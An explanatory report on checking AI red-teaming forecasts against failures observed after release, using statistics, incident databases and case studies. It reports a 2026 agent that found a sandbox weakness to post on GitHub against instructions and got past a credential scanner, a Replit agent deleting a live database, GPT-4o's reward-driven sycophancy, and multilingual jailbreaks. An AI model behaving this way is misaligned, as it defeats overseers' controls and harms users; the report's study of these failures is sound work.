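Checking a forecast would also be difficult. The developer would have to publish it before release and then count the successful misuse that followed, including cases that its own monitoring missed. If the forecast were 0.26 successes a year, as in the invented example, and exactly right, there would still be a 77% chance of no successes in the first year. The developer could test the method much sooner on frequent kinds of misuse, such as fraud.

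## Comparing predictions with failures seen after release

A developer can check forecasts of frequent failures, such as abusive replies, within weeks of a release. The developer lists the kinds of failure testers predicted and the kinds that appeared in use, then compares them. This comparison has four possible results.

| | Seen in use | Not seen in use |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Correct warning | False alarm, or a failure that was rare, repaired or unrecorded |
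| Not predicted | Missed failure | Nothing to record |

Suppose testers predict 40 kinds of failure. After release, 25 of these appear, along with 10 that the testers did not predict. The testers predicted 25 of the 35 kinds that appeared (71%), and 25 of their 40 predictions were correct (63%). They cannot calculate overall accuracy, because they would have to count the kinds of failure that nobody predicted or saw.

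Both percentages depend on how broadly the developer defines a failure. A prediction that a chatbot will give bad medical advice will come true for almost any popular chatbot, but a prediction that it will tell a parent to give a child twice the safe dose of a painkiller may not. The developer should therefore settle its definitions before release, as Williams and colleagues did with their judge's instructions.

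### Warnings that don't come true

A predicted failure may never be observed after release because the finding was wrong. The tester may have misread a harmless answer, or the model may have treated the scenario as fiction. The failure may also be real but rare, the developer may have fixed it before release, or customers may be encountering it without anyone recording it. A developer that has kept the tested version can usually tell these explanations apart.

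| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Have other people review the output, and repeat the test on the version that failed | They reject the verdict, or the failure doesn't recur |
| Repaired | Run the same test on the tested and released versions | Only the tested version fails |
| Rare | Test the released version, then look for the triggering situation in a random sample of real conversations | The version fails, but few customers reach the situation |
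| Unrecorded | Add known examples of the failure to the conversations that the monitor reads | The monitor misses many of them |

The repeat tests need many tries, because a failure with a low chance per try can easily be missed in a few. The comparison also depends on what share of failures the monitor catches. Suppose testers forecast five failures per 100,000 conversations, and a monitor checks 100,000 conversations and flags none. If the monitor catches every failure, a correct forecast would lead to this result only 0.7% of the time. If it catches one failure in five, a correct forecast would lead to this result 37% of the time, so the forecast could easily be right.

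If a developer fixes a problem that red teamers found, the problem may not appear after release, which can make their prediction look wrong. The testers who heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice gave a useful warning even if no customer ever hears the imitation. Outsiders usually can't credit testers for such warnings because they don't know what the developer changed. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which draws on 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, notes that companies usually record engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring in unpublished internal documents.

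### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release.

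OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's launch process did not include a test for it. The automated tests it did run generally produced good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, although some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

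OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of user rating that the update was trained on. The training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this reward probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to do well in a test that uses them, whether or not its answers are good for people.

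Sycophancy counts as a missed failure in the four-way comparison. "Slightly off" doesn't specify what will go wrong or how often, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but it was still a reason to investigate before launching.

It is harder to say how much weight such impressions deserve in general. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account doesn't cover how testers felt about the others. If testers are uneasy about most updates, including the good ones, their unease is a poor predictor of problems after release.

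The case is also a poor test of red teaming. OpenAI reserved red teaming for models near the frontier and for risky new products, and it mentions none in its account of this update. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, but sycophancy affects users who have no malicious intent.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message (the model's standing instructions) that had unintended effects. Testing with a different system message can miss a failure that customers will see.

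OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the rollout. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system message to reduce the harm. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

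OpenAI also concluded that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery probably does more damage in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet, so a forecast based on the previous year's use could have underestimated the harm even if it had the failure rate right. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of sycophantic replies or of people harmed, so outsiders can't use the case to check a predicted rate.

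### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, a failure that short tests are likely to miss. The model may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

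This can badly distort a forecast. Suppose 99% of conversations have five replies each, and the safeguards in them fail once in 100,000 replies. The other 1% have 200 replies each, and the safeguards fail once in 1,000 replies. In 100,000 conversations, the short ones produce about five failures and the long ones about 200. A forecaster who applied the short conversations' failure rate to every reply would predict about seven failures instead of about 205.

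OpenAI published its acknowledgement after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, and wrote that it had learned about the weakness over time. It didn't say whether testers had found the weakness before users did, so outsiders can't tell whether testers missed it or correctly warned about it and the company had yet to act.

After a later update to GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The model could therefore still fail in almost one in twenty of these conversations. To estimate how many people this affects, a forecaster would need to know how many real conversations resemble them. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates for risks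 that emerge gradually.

### A persistent agent in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) better documents what happened after a failure. It describes a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff access and monitored what the model did. The model soon behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't caught.

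In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the task's public instructions asked for them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it got past a scanner that had blocked it from using a login credential.

Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction. Their behavior couldn't show testers what a more persistent model would do after running into many restrictions, so tests designed for those models predicted this model's behavior poorly.

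OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new adversarial tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had not seen any serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed.

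This is useful evidence that a developer can turn field failures into better tests. However, OpenAI didn't publish the number of sessions before or after the pause, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious failures. Replaying known incidents also reveals little about new kinds of failure, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month OpenAI published its account.

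OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The post shared a better training method, which did no obvious harm, but the model could have leaked something more sensitive in the same way.

### Following complaints with a count

User complaints are much more informative when someone can count how often the failure occurs across all of a product's replies. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's replies for verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

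The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* adds that an optional "Nerdy" style accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the rest. A test that used only ChatGPT's other styles would have missed most of the problem.

Software can count a word almost perfectly, so judge error hardly matters here. Sycophancy and bad advice are much harder to count. The published percentages give only the change, not the share of replies that mentioned a goblin.

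### Collections of public incidents

People outside the companies can't search private conversations, so they collect public reports. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, contained 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A developer may find few incidents involving its own products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) started with 1,130 incidents from the database and linked 320 to the 47 AI vendors it studied.

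In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 in which a substantial part of a chatbot's conversation was public. False or invented information was the most common problem, appearing in over a third of cases. The researchers attributed 76% of cases to flaws in the model and 15% to deliberate abuse.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found far more abuse than appears in *RealHarm*, identifying malicious use in 198 of 499 incidents involving generative AI (40%). *RealHarm* includes only text chatbots and harm to the organisations that run them, while Li's team included fake images, audio and video, and harm to anyone. A forecaster could therefore make abuse look rare or common by choosing one collection over the other.

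Only 19 of the incidents in Li's study (4%) involved a model's weakness to adversarial prompts, which is what many red teams test. Many malicious users relied on deepfakes instead. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind fake sexual images, it was built on an openly available model, so people could use such tools even if a chatbot refused every request for these images.

Red teams' work on adversarial prompts may still be useful. It may have prevented some attacks, and successful attackers have little reason to report what they did. But most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, so testing only for effects on users would miss much of the harm.

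*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares public events directly with the contents of a security test. The registry has 487 records of events involving AI agents and related systems.

| How the event came to light | Records | With documented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosing a weakness | 199 | 2 |
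| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The test was InjecAgent, which contains 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker hides instructions in material that one of the agent's tools returns. InjecAgent therefore can't reproduce any of the 92 failures that involved no attacker. In one of these, a coding agent on the programming service Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

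Kumar and colleagues examined only one test, so the gap may be smaller in a developer's full set of tests. Their employer also sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in the subject. Still, the gap doesn't depend on how they classified borderline events, since every InjecAgent case includes an attacker by design.

The bottom two rows of the table do not show that only 5 of 285 warnings came true. Companies may have repaired many of the weaknesses, and if criminals later exploited a weakness, the registry could list the attack separately in the top row.

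Incident collections can also help developers test their safeguards. Le Jeune and colleagues ran ten moderation systems on the 68 conversations and on corrected versions of them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the originals and none of the corrected versions. LLM Guard flagged 52 originals but also 35 corrected versions. The researchers also gave GPT-4o a list of hazards to look for, and it flagged 61 originals and 5 corrected versions.

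These results may make filters look worse than they are. If a product already had a filter, the failures it stopped never became public incidents, so the collection contains only those it let through.

### What testers miss about users

Testers can miss a failure because they don't use the product as its customers do. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Few of them used research on users to decide what to test. The interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One tester worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, checking whether a government chatbot would repeat them.

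Experts didn't always anticipate the problems that testing missed. Psychologists helped one company develop a therapy chatbot, but its users often found standard psychological questionnaires confusing or unsatisfying when an AI system sent them. Long assessments made some users anxious. The questionnaires were sound, so an expert checking their wording would have found nothing wrong.

Another company's survey found that older people were unlikely to trust the technology again after an AI system gave one false weather or disaster alert. A tester would probably record that alert as one error, but it could do more harm later if someone who received it ignores a real warning.

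Some failures are left out of predictions because managers don't want to hear about them. One tester recalled a boss hinting that the defending team should win. Another described managers halting the test after the testers broke into a weather system that the defenders couldn't repair. Anyone comparing the official test report with later incidents might blame the testers for missing a failure they had found.

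These interviews show how failures can go unnoticed, but not how often this happens. The sample was small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, found a related problem through 26 interviews and visits to three public events. Members of the public could test only systems that companies had already built, so they had no direct say in the design.

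### Why thirty incidents give no rate

Suppose a newspaper finds 30 incidents in which a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. To calculate the failure rate, a forecaster needs to know how many conversations the chatbot had and what share of its failures became public.

| Conversations | Share of failures reported | Actual failures | Failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 60 | 6 |
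| 1 million | 1% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 60 | 0.006 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 3,000 | 0.3 |

The highest rate is 50,000 times the lowest, and all four rates are consistent with the 30 incidents. The count may also be too high. The AI Incident Database has about four reports per incident, so 30 news reports might describe only seven or eight events.

Publicity affects which failures people report. Li and colleagues suspect that the public hears too much about sensational cases such as deepfakes, and too little about people secretly using AI at work or school. If reports double after a famous case, the failure may have become more common, or people may just have learned to recognise it. Li and colleagues also note that the databases tend to miss harms that build up over months, because they define an incident as a single event.

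Comparisons within a collection can mislead too. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, Kumar and colleagues found documented harm in 54% of those with fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those with assistants. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but these figures can't show it, because about 92% of the assistant records were researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, compared with 44% of the fully autonomous ones. A few sources also strongly affect the results. Removing the ten largest raised the overall share of records with documented harm from 24% to 40%.

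A developer can estimate how many failures go unreported by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose a monitor finds 100 real failures and users report 30, including six that the monitor also found. Users then reported 6% of the failures the monitor found. If they reported the same share of all failures, there were about 500 (30 ÷ 0.06). The true number is probably higher, because dramatic failures are more likely both to trigger the monitor and to be reported by users.

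This method doesn't work for public collections whose sources overlap. Kumar's team merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, but warns that the duplicates can't be used to work out how many events were never disclosed.

Developers can avoid many of these problems by checking a random sample of their own conversations, as Williams and colleagues did after each release. But privacy rules and customers' choices leave gaps in the sample. Suppose the developer can examine 80% of conversations and finds 10 failures per 100,000. If the other 20% include people's most sensitive questions and have a failure rate of 50 per 100,000, the overall rate is 18 per 100,000. The grader's mistakes, discussed earlier, add error even if the sample is complete.

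### What official guidance asks for

NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1), voluntary guidance from July 2024, warns that results from tests before release may not hold in real conditions. It suggests that organisations run regular adversarial tests, monitor systems after release, and give users and affected communities ways to report problems. It also suggests documenting incidents and reviewing how the organisation responded.

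NIST used the profile in an October 2024 red-teaming exercise. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. For instance, Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in languages such as Marathi or Gujarati. Some of the profile's categories were reportedly too vague to be useful. NIST never published the results, so outsiders can't check which of the 139 findings later occurred in real use.

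The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models, to disclose how they carry out adversarial testing, as Singh and colleagues note. The Act also requires them to track and report serious incidents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to monitor their models after release and update their risk assessments with what they learn. They also agree to report serious incidents to the authorities within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

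These incident reports should mean that fewer severe harms go unrecorded, but they won't provide a failure rate unless the developer also discloses how much people used the model. Neither the NIST profile nor the code gives a method for comparing a predicted failure rate with the rate measured after release.
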